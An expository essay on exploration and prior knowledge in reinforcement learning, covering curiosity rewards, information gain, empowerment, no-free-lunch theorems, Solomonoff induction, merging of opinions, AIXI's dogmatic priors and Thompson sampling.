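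Curiosity of this kind fails when part of the environment is random. If a television shows static, each picture is as unpredictable as the last, so an agent watching it keeps receiving a high reward and has no reason to leave. One remedy is to count only prediction errors about things that the agent's actions affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how Burda and colleagues defeated this remedy by giving the agent a remote control, which made the random pictures depend on its actions.

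Rewarding an agent for seeing unfamiliar pictures would solve the problem if the television only switched between a few of them. But if the television always showed new pictures, as in an example from *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), the agent could keep watching forever.

### Why information gain fades

Information gain, the change in an agent's beliefs, can also concern the whole environment. If w(ν) is the agent's probability for environment ν before the percept and w′(ν) its probability afterwards, then

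information gain = Σ_ν w′(ν) log₂ [ w′(ν) / w(ν) ]

Suppose that each time the agent looks at the television, the screen is white or black with equal probability. The agent doesn't know this, and at first thinks every probability of white between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Prediction error here is surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the agent had given to the colour it sees. The table assumes the agent has seen white and black equally often so far.

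| Looks so far | Expected surprise of the next look (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 |

The agent always gives the next colour a probability of one half, so the surprise stays at one bit. Part of that surprise comes from not knowing how often the screen is white, and the rest would remain even if the agent knew. Expected information gain measures only the first part, which shrinks as the agent learns.

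Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. A prior has finite entropy if a finite number of bits is enough, on average, to identify the true environment. An agent with such a prior has only a finite amount to learn, so its expected information gain must go to zero. For example, an agent that considered only whole percentages for the probability of white could expect to learn at most 6.7 bits, however long it watched.

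Laurent Orseau and colleagues designed knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to learn about their environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two versions. An entropy-seeking agent chooses actions whose results are hardest to predict. This works in a deterministic environment, where results are unpredictable only because the agent doesn't yet know enough, but the television would distract it. An information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain instead, so it would leave the television once it could learn more elsewhere. It also plans ahead, so it would walk down a familiar part of the chain to reach an untried link.

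Cohen and colleagues combine information gain with an ordinary reward. Their agent usually exploits, but sometimes follows "expeditions", plans of any length that promise the most information, and does so less often as there is less to learn. It decides at each step whether to follow an expedition, rather than committing to one in advance. At each step of a 20-step expedition, the probability that it follows the plan is at most 1 in 8,400, so it will very rarely complete one this way. The agent's guarantee covers only what happens eventually, so it doesn't imply that the agent will solve the chain quickly.

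Calculating information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible environment, so practical systems use substitutes. Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 rewarded agents for improving their predictions instead of for prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a separate network to estimate how much error will remain after learning, and rewards only the error above that level. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random transitions, its agent learned faster and ended with a more accurate model than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rarely seen states.

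Bhaskara and Wang's measure also excludes errors that the agent can't remove, even if a better learner could. Suppose the television showed numbers from Turing's unpredictable program on the Manchester computer. An ideal information-seeking agent could learn something from them, but an agent with an ordinary network would do better to treat them as noise and leave.

Even so, an agent can waste its time on facts that are learnable but irrelevant. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the "curse of curiosity". Identifying a realistic environment takes an enormous or infinite number of bits, so an agent that seeks all of them may spend its life on irrelevant ones. An agent that seeks information gain would ignore the static but might memorise a telephone directory. A Bayes-adaptive agent would read the directory only if it expected to need a number.

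### Empowerment

Another possible goal is control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 that an agent should seek empowerment, which for a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. Empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits at a junction where four actions reliably lead to four different corridors, and zero in a locked cell where every action has the same result.

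An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to watch static it can't affect, but it might keep using a working remote control. If 16 buttons reliably select 16 different channels, the agent has 4 bits of empowerment for as long as it holds the remote, even though its information gain falls to zero once it knows what the buttons do.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how these three goals relate to successful exploration in Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft. Players gather food, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

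The analysis covered 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults aged 18 to 25, none of whom had seen the game before. The players watched a short video about the controller and could then play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. The children took over 1,300 actions on average and the adults over 2,700.

The researchers also trained agents from scratch for a million time steps each. Thirteen agents received a reward for information gain, thirteen for the entropy, or variety, of the states they visited, and thirteen for the game's achievements. Other agents acted at random. The researchers did not train any agents to seek empowerment, because calculating it takes too much computation.

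Adults outperformed both groups of curious agents on all five measures of exploration, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. The information-gain agents roughly matched the children except on map coverage, where the children did better. They also beat the entropy agents on every measure but one. In an earlier version with the same title, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) report that agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance.

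Among adults, players with higher entropy, information gain and empowerment got further in the game. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that do nothing useful. The 2025 version found no significant link between information gain and progress in adults either, so the adult result for information gain seems fragile.

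The correlation between empowerment and human performance in Crafter also can't establish that empowerment drove that performance, though Lidayan and colleagues write that it appeared to. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can bring about, so a player who unlocks more of them will almost inevitably score higher on a measure of control, whatever their reason for playing.

The agents trained to seek entropy scored lower on entropy than the other trained agents. The researchers measured entropy on a simplified description of the game, which covered what the player faced and carried and any improvement in the player's condition. The agents saw the game in much more detail, so they may have pursued variety that made no difference to the game, much as a curious agent watches static.

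Some players talked to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often (for example, "I need meat!") also reached more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.80. This result is very tentative because the sample is so small, and the keenest players may simply have talked more about their goals.

Differences in knowledge may explain as much as differences in motivation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but picked ones less likely to work, because they knew less about how such a world might behave. The agents had no earlier experience. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave them labels such as "tree" instead of raw images, but an untrained network can't infer from the label that trees contain wood.

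## What learning cannot supply for itself

The adults who played Crafter expected trees to contain wood because they had learned about trees elsewhere. That learning drew on earlier learning, and the chain has to start with something the learner did not learn.

### Hume's problem of induction

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked why we expect bread to nourish us tomorrow just because it did so yesterday. His argument runs roughly as follows:

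1. When we draw a conclusion about things we have not observed from things we have, we assume that the first will resemble the second.
2. Logic alone cannot establish this assumption, since there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change.
3. Experience cannot establish it either. The assumption has worked well so far, but anyone who infers from this that it will keep working is relying on it again.
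4. Nothing other than logic or experience could establish it.
5. So we have no good argument for it.

Hume thought that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, and that no argument leads them to expect this. He did not advise them to stop relying on the expectation. In an agent, it would count as built-in knowledge.

### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a version of this argument for machines in 1980. He argued that a learner cannot generalise without bias, which he defined as anything, other than the data, that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another.

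Suppose a program learns to sort objects into two groups by starting with every possible rule and discarding those that an example contradicts. For every surviving rule that puts a new object in the first group, another rule puts it in the second and agrees about everything else. The examples can't have eliminated only one of these two rules, because the rules differ only on an object the program hasn't seen. Exactly half of the surviving rules therefore put any new object in each group, so the program can classify only the objects in its examples.

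A designer can avoid this by allowing only rules written in a particular language. But Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warn in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that if the language is unsuitable, the program may be unable to describe the right rule, and so unable to learn it. They proposed letting the program extend its language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest plausible extensions. The program is then no longer limited to its first language, but the sources that guide it are also a bias.

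### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this point into a theorem about averages, the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple version. If there are k possible labels and every way of labelling a set of objects is equally likely, then any learning algorithm will on average mislabel a fraction (k − 1)/k of the objects outside its training data. With two labels that is one half, the same as guessing.

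Suppose a cleaning robot has visited three of the five rooms in a house and found all three dirty. Each of the other two may be dirty or clean, so there are four possibilities. The table shows what share of those two rooms the robot gets right under each of three guesses.

| Actual state of the two rooms | Guess: dirty, dirty | Guess: clean, clean | Guess: dirty, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, dirty | 100% | 0% | 50% |
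| Dirty, clean | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Clean, dirty | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Clean, clean | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The remaining guess, clean then dirty, also averages 50%, and so does any random choice among the four. A cleverer learning rule may lead the robot to a different guess, but no guess has a better average.

Even a pattern that looks obvious has this problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. In the three known examples, it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 gives 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them computes x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x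 − 11) and takes the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9.

A common recommendation in learning theory is to choose from a small family of rules, because a small family is unlikely to contain a rule that fits the examples by chance. This doesn't help in choosing between the two rules here, because their families are the same size. The rule that leaves numbers unchanged belongs to a family of 361 straight lines, and the other rule belongs to a family of 361 cubic formulas.

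Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same problem arises if people learned long ago which families to trust, or if evolution built that trust into them. In their toy model of evolution, each creature is born with one of the possible rules and survives the day if its rule gives the right answer for that day's number. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about all three. But if the first generation contained all the rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance. They suggest that in real evolution simple rules were more common from the beginning, because molecules can form simple computing devices.

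### Is every possibility equally likely?

The natural reply is that the world is nothing like a random draw from all possibilities. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* points out that if it were, a sky that had been blue for 1,000 years would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses the assumption of a random draw as absurd for any real situation.

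Treating every sequence as equally likely is also a much stronger assumption than it looks. If the sky took one of two colours each year and every sequence of colours were equally likely, the chance of 1,000 years of the same colour would be 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹. An agent with this prior could watch that happen and still learn nothing about the next year's colour, because it is in effect certain that each year's colour is an independent coin toss. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's complaint that people who favour such a prior are "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

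An agent can also spread belief evenly in more than one way. The earlier agent, which chose between two options, gave equal probability to every success rate rather than to every sequence of results. If the robot likewise gives equal probability to every proportion of dirty rooms, then after three dirty rooms it gives each remaining room a 4/5 chance of being dirty. The expected score is then 80% for the guess "dirty, dirty" and 20% for "clean, clean".

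Wolpert agreed that a non-uniform world could favour one learner over another, but he argued that as many priors favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A. To justify preferring one learner, we therefore have to say how the world is non-uniform, not just that it is. The evidence for that (blue skies, for example) all comes from the past, so Hume's third premise applies to it.

Wolpert is right about that, but his argument concerns what we can justify, and learning plainly does work. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a learner's success depends on how well its bias, meaning its preference for some rules over others, matches the rules that hold in the world. A learner with a suitable bias can do very well, but it can't have got its first bias from its own data.

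### Solomonoff's universal prior

If some bias has to come first, a designer might look for one that suits almost any world with a pattern in it. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a bias in 1964. Imagine choosing a computer's program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the output begins with the sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

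The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. An agent that uses M as its prior gives some probability to every pattern that a computer could produce, and more to those with shorter programs.

Suppose such an agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing the more probable next digit. If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the agent makes at most K mistakes, even if it goes on predicting forever. However long the sequence gets, M gives it a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Whenever the agent is wrong, the digit that came had a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. After more than K mistakes, the probability would be below 2⁻ᴷ, which is impossible.

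The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the choice of computer is a bias as well. The invariance theorem limits how much it matters. For two universal computers U and V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V, which is the same for every x. If c is 1,000 bits, a pattern with a 100-bit program on V has a program of at most 1,100 bits on U. An agent that uses U then makes at most 1,100 mistakes instead of 100. In this sense, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prediction works whichever computer one picks.

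A thousand extra mistakes hardly matter in an endless sequence of predictions, but the theorem guarantees the robot nothing when it has only five rooms to inspect. One can design a universal computer on which "dirty in the first three rooms and clean afterwards" has a shorter program than "dirty everywhere". According to Ebtekar and colleagues, universal priors can distribute belief in any way over sequences of a given length.

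No computer can calculate M exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce more output. The guarantee also applies only to prediction. An agent that acts may start with a prior that makes it permanently avoid some action, so it never sees the evidence that would correct that prior.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on a starting point, so their theory measures how simple something is relative to all the information the learner can already access. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "text of Hamlet" specify the whole play, while someone else might need every line. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method can predict better than theirs only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. Their theory makes the learner's starting point explicit but does not remove it.

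### Sensors, actions and goals

An agent needs sensors as well as a prior before its first percept, and it can't learn about anything that never affects those sensors, even indirectly. This limit is looser than it seems, since people have built telescopes and Geiger counters to detect things their eyes can't. But they needed hands to build these instruments, which have to produce something a person can see or hear. The actions available to an agent therefore limit what it can learn.

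The agent also needs a learning rule. A program can improve how it learns, but some rule has to govern that improvement. Turing compared this rule to a constitution, which stays fixed while lesser rules change.

Computing power sets another limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its world cannot hold an exact model of that world, because the model would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. The agent's model therefore has to leave things out, and how much it leaves out depends on the agent's memory and speed. The agent could acquire more of both, but only by using what it already has.

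Finally, the agent needs a performance measure, or some goal that stands in for one. Samuel's program would have learned to lose its pieces if he had reversed one sign. An agent can learn what its owner wants, but this will change its behavior only if it already has some reason to act on those wishes.

Even all this does not guarantee learning. Thorisson (2021) notes that learning also depends on the regularities in the world and the data available at a given time, and a designer may control neither.

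### What a measurement adds to control

Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, worked out how much an agent can gain by looking at something before acting on it. They measured disorder by entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state. A switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has an entropy of one bit, and a switch that is certainly at 0 has none. If X is the state of the system before the agent acts and C is the action the agent chooses, then

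reduction in entropy ≤ greatest reduction by blind action + I(X; C)

A blind action is one the agent chooses without any information about X. The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is zero for a blind agent.

Suppose the agent wants the switch at 0 and can either flip it or leave it alone. If the agent is blind, the switch is still equally likely to end in either position, whatever the agent does. An agent that can see the switch flips it only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0. The agent has gained one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, the switch ends at 0 nine times in ten, leaving 0.47 bits of entropy. The agent has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as many as the reading supplied.

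The proof treats an agent that takes a reading before acting as a set of blind agents, one for each possible reading. The reading lowers the agent's uncertainty about the system by I(X; C) on average. The agent can then remove no more of the remaining entropy than a blind agent could if it started with the same uncertainty.

An agent can also receive information without benefiting from it. If the switch is already at 0 nine times in ten, a reading from the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits. But an agent that always trusts the sensor will end with the switch at 0 nine times in ten, the same as before it acted.

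The designer can sometimes replace a measurement with a better action. If the agent has a reset button that puts the switch at 0 from either position, it can remove the whole bit of entropy without measuring the switch's position. The theorem's limit is then very loose. With a perfect sensor, the limit is two bits, one for the button and one for the sensor, although the switch has only one to remove. Lowering entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent that always puts the switch at 1 removes just as much entropy but is no use to an owner who wanted it at 0.

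### How much should a designer build in?

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a designer should add to this minimum. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues for very little. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building in what people knew about the subject. This always helped at first, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, which can discover the rest.

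Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper. He says that if an agent's computing power stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve it. A robot that has to work this year with the processor it has is in roughly that position. His history is also slightly oversimplified. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, used openings and scoring rules that chess masters had helped prepare.

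Defenders of built-in structure have pointed to further examples of it in successful learning systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, citing convolutional networks for vision. These networks apply the same detectors at every position in an image, so one that has learned to recognise a cat in the left corner can also recognise it in the right. People built this knowledge about pictures into the networks. The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued in 2018 that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used a tree search supplied by its programmers rather than one it had learned. He thinks machines should start with notions such as objects, places and causes.

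Brooks and Marcus are right that the successful systems always had some built-in structure, but the trend since then has favoured Sutton's view. Ebtekar and colleagues note that methods with even less built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have added another argument, the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they conclude that an agent needs to update its approximations continuously. For example, an agent with room for a single number can't store the time of sunset for every day of the year. But if it updates that number each day to the previous day's sunset time, it will be wrong by only a minute or two on most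 days, and no fixed number would do nearly as well.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on the same underlying description of reality as they grow. If so, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds could cope with the real one without further learning. The two hypotheses may suit different kinds of knowledge. An agent can learn in simulation that dropped plates fall, because this is true in every kitchen, but it has to learn which corner of a particular kitchen gets dirty on Fridays by being there.

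Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to a different source of starting knowledge, the human writing and judgements that language models learn from. They argue that an agent whose reward comes from human judges can't discover a strategy that the judges underrate. They want agents to learn instead from signals in their environment, such as exam results for a tutor or measured carbon dioxide for a climate project. They suggest that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits and would have needed experiments to learn better. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as wanting AI "to discover new things that humans don't know".

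Silver and Sutton's own best example began with human knowledge. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. The proofs of late 2026 also came from models that had started with human writing. This evidence supports giving an agent human knowledge and then letting it learn more from experience, more than it supports leaving that knowledge out. Silver and Sutton also leave goals partly to people. In their scheme, a user's wishes determine which signals count as reward, and that choice is corrected over time according to how satisfied the user is.

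How much to build in also depends on how much harm a mistake does. The argument that Solomonoff's agent makes at most K mistakes works for any prior. If the agent gives the true pattern a prior probability of w, it makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes in predicting it. A designer who doubles w therefore lowers this limit by one mistake, and one who wrongly halves w raises it by one. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games against itself without harm, so built-in knowledge of Go would have prevented little harm. But even one fall may seriously damage a robot that is learning about stairs.

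## When starting beliefs stop mattering, and when they never do

An agent that only predicts recovers easily from poor starting beliefs, and after enough experience its behaviour becomes nearly independent of its built-in knowledge. But if an agent chooses what it sees, the influence of that knowledge may never fade, however much experience the agent gets.

### Observers who see the same events

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main result in favour of the claim, which concerns the merging of opinions. Suppose that two observers, P and Q, start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of percepts. After n percepts, let

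dₙ = the largest value, over all future events A, of | P(A | first n percepts) − Q(A | first n percepts) |

An event here can concern the next percept or the whole infinite future. If every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q. If P and Q give positive probability to exactly the same events, this happens with probability 1 under both.

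QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, gives a proof based on the ratio of Q's probability for the percepts so far to P's. Under P's beliefs, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its present value, and any such ratio that never goes below zero must settle down. A new percept changes the ratio only if the observers gave that percept different probabilities, so once the ratio has almost stopped moving, they must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

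In the lecture's example, a sceptic first expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 simulated tosses, the sceptic gives the next toss a 63.5% chance of heads and the optimist 64.7%. They still differ more about the distant future, because dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. QuantEcon points out that the theorem does not strictly cover this coin, since both observers give probability zero to a rate of exactly 65%, but a different theorem guarantees that they will agree.

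The observers can agree about which finite sequences are possible and still never converge on the same forecasts. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time, and the other that it does so two thirds of the time. Both give some probability to every finite sequence of tosses, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency, and no number of tosses will change either one's forecast. Leike uses this example to show that agreement about finite sequences is a weaker condition than the one Blackwell and Dubins need. He also cites a converse, which implies that observers who agree about the possible finite sequences can be sure of merging only if the stronger condition holds.

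Bayesians often use such results to answer the complaint that personal probabilities are subjective. Stewart and Nielsen (2018) describe this reply in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* as the claim that initial subjectivity matters only for a while if the priors are similar enough. But *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) objects that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what one forecaster believes about the two sets of forecasts. It doesn't follow that either forecaster is right.

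Q can be the process that actually produces the percepts. If P's prior gives that process a positive probability w, then P gives every event at least w times its true probability, so the condition holds and P's forecasts approach the true ones. Such an observer can become almost certain that all ravens are black after seeing only some of them.

### Agents that choose what they see

The theorem assumes that both observers receive the same percepts. Two agents with different priors may choose different actions and therefore receive different percepts.

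The theorem still applies to a single agent if we imagine an outside observer who knows the agent's policy and predicts the history it will produce. Cohen and colleagues use it this way in their 2020 paper. If the agent's prior allows for the true environment, its predictions about the results of its own policy become accurate. But the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes, and it would need those predictions to discover a better policy.

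The earlier problem with two options illustrates this. With a discount factor of 0.8, if the agent's first try of the unknown option fails, it switches permanently to the known one, which gives a reward of 0.6. If the unknown option's true success rate is 0.9, this will happen to one such agent in ten. The agent learns nothing about the unknown option by taking the known one, so it never corrects the mistake.

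A second agent might start as if it had already seen the unknown option succeed five times. After one failure, it would still give the next try a 75% chance of success, so it would try again. Both agents have seen the same failure, but the first now takes 0.6 forever, while the second will probably end up with 0.9.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that a shop that doesn't know which of two prices will earn it more may settle on the worse one forever, even if it experiments in the best possible way. Patience makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the example with two options, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up if its first two tries both fail, which happens to one agent in a hundred when the true success rate is 0.9.

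### A rational agent that stops exploring

Rothschild's shop needs some bad luck to go wrong. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can miss a better action without any.

The agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until some step i and 1 from then on, but the agent doesn't know i, and the risky action may never give 1. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to "never" and 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so step 0 gets 1/4, step 1 gets 1/12 and step 2 gets 1/24. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

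At step 0 the agent should explore. With probability 1/4 the risky action immediately gives a reward of 1, and the agent can collect 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise the agent misses one reward and returns to the safe action, which is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the risky action is therefore worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, while always playing safe is worth 0.5.

Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try can then be worth at most

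102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The safe action pays the same in every case, so taking it provides no evidence, and waiting doesn't change the calculation. The agent will never explore again.

The same calculation shows that a much earlier failure is enough:

| Step of the latest failed try | Probability that the risky action never pays | Most that another try could be worth |
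|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.633 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.542 |
| 9 | 92% | 0.496 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.455 |

Any failure from step 9 onwards ends the exploration, so the agent will make at most ten unsuccessful tries in total. If the risky action starts to yield reward at step 1,000, every agent with this prior will miss the change and get half the reward it could have had from then on. The agent always considered this possible. Its prior gave step 1,000 a probability of about one in two million, and the failed tries raised that probability, but never enough to make it worth testing.

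### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

One might blame the narrow prior in this example, which covers only one kind of environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a prior over every environment that a computer could simulate. It extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to agents that act. If w(ν) is the prior probability of environment ν, AIXI predicts percepts with the mixture

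ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward according to ξ. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what a learner could achieve if computation were unlimited.

A prior is universal if it gives every environment in this class a positive probability. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters for prediction, but Leike and Hutter proved that no such limit applies to AIXI. For any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy seems likely to earn more than some tiny amount.

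Their proof starts with a policy π, such as "never leave the corner". They then construct an environment, which one could call the punishing world. While the agent follows π, this world produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. If the agent ever does anything else, the world pays a reward of 0 from that moment on. The new prior gives the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and shrinks all the ordinary weights:

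ξ′ = ½ × (punishing world) + (ε/2) × ξ

Here ε is any small positive number. Every environment keeps some of its probability, so the new prior is still universal. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows, and only their ratio matters. With ε = 0.01, the punishing world has 100 times the weight of all the ordinary ones combined, or about 99% of the total.

Now suppose the agent has followed π so far. Everything it has seen was equally likely under the punishing world and the ordinary mixture, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed. The agent is still 99% sure of the punishing world, however long it has followed π.

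If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary ones, so deviating is worth at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

If the agent keeps following π, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from following π, staying with π is the better choice. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because it can make the agent stick to any given policy, much as fear of punishment can make a person conform to an ideology.

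The agent could be in an environment where leaving the corner would earn it a reward of 1 forever. It gives that environment a positive probability and updates its beliefs perfectly, but it will stay in the corner for a reward of 0.02 and never see the evidence that would change its mind.

Leike and Hutter also describe a prior that makes every action look equally good to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. It comes from a computer that scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before they take effect. Each action leads to the same results when averaged over the possible scramblings.

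These priors are artificial, and no sensible designer would choose them, but they show that a designer can't rely on universality alone to make an agent learn. Milder versions of the dogmatic prior may also be natural. Suppose the agent currently earns s per step and assigns probability q to the possibility that trying something new would end all reward. Trying it is worth at most 1 − q, so the agent won't try it if q is greater than 1 − s. That threshold is 50% for an agent that earns 0.5 per step, but only 10% for one that earns 0.9. The second agent has less to lose by being too careful, since no environment could give it more than 0.1 extra per step.

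### What it takes to learn eventually

Researchers have therefore looked for agents that overcome their priors in every environment of a large class. They measure success by the gap

V*(h) − V(h)

where V(h) is the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy after history h and V*(h) is the best that any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap approaches zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far approaches zero.

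Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and an agent picks the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes just ten bad choices in its first 1,000 steps, and its average gap approaches zero, so it meets the weak standard. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each bad choice, and the bad choices never end, so the agent fails the strong standard. The agent that stopped trying the risky action fails both standards because its gap stays at 0.5 forever.

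Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so even an agent that has already wrecked itself can meet them.

A deterministic agent, such as AIXI, can't be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It would have to keep exploring, sometimes for long stretches, and its policy would be clearly worse than the best one at the start of each such stretch. A randomising agent can make these stretches less and less likely without ever ruling them out.

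Exploring at random less and less often doesn't work either. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and a valuable opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Even if it tried the right action every time it explored, its expected number of tries at these steps over an endless life would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and there is a 29% chance that it would never try the action at any of them.

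### Exploring more than the prior recommends

Thompson sampling does much better. The agent draws one possible environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the agent keeps each draw for enough steps to cover almost all of the future's discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps cover 99% of that weight. The agent gradually raises this percentage, so it keeps later draws for longer.

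The method works because the probability the agent assigns to the true environment almost never falls close to zero. Misleading percepts can lower it, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. The agent therefore keeps drawing the true environment and following the best policy for it. If it draws a wrong environment in which it expects to do better, it tests that expectation and finds that it is false.

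In the example with the risky action, if an agent's latest failure was at step 100, about one in 103 of its draws would still be an environment where the action eventually becomes rewarding. The agent would keep testing the action, less and less often, and would eventually discover if it had become rewarding at step 1,000. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred is an ordinary environment, and in some of these the best policy is to leave the corner. If the punishment doesn't exist, the first reward the agent gets outside the corner proves this, and the agent permanently drops the dogma.

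Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap approaches zero, but also that Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In their counterexample, the agent believes a detour of several steps might lead to a better reward, but it leads nowhere. The agent sometimes draws an environment where the detour leads to the reward, takes the first step and keeps going, although it would do better to turn back. These detours become rarer but never stop, and the gap they open doesn't shrink. Cohen and colleagues later cited this paper for the claim that Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. But the paper leaves that question open, and its result about the expected gap doesn't settle it, because neither standard implies the other.

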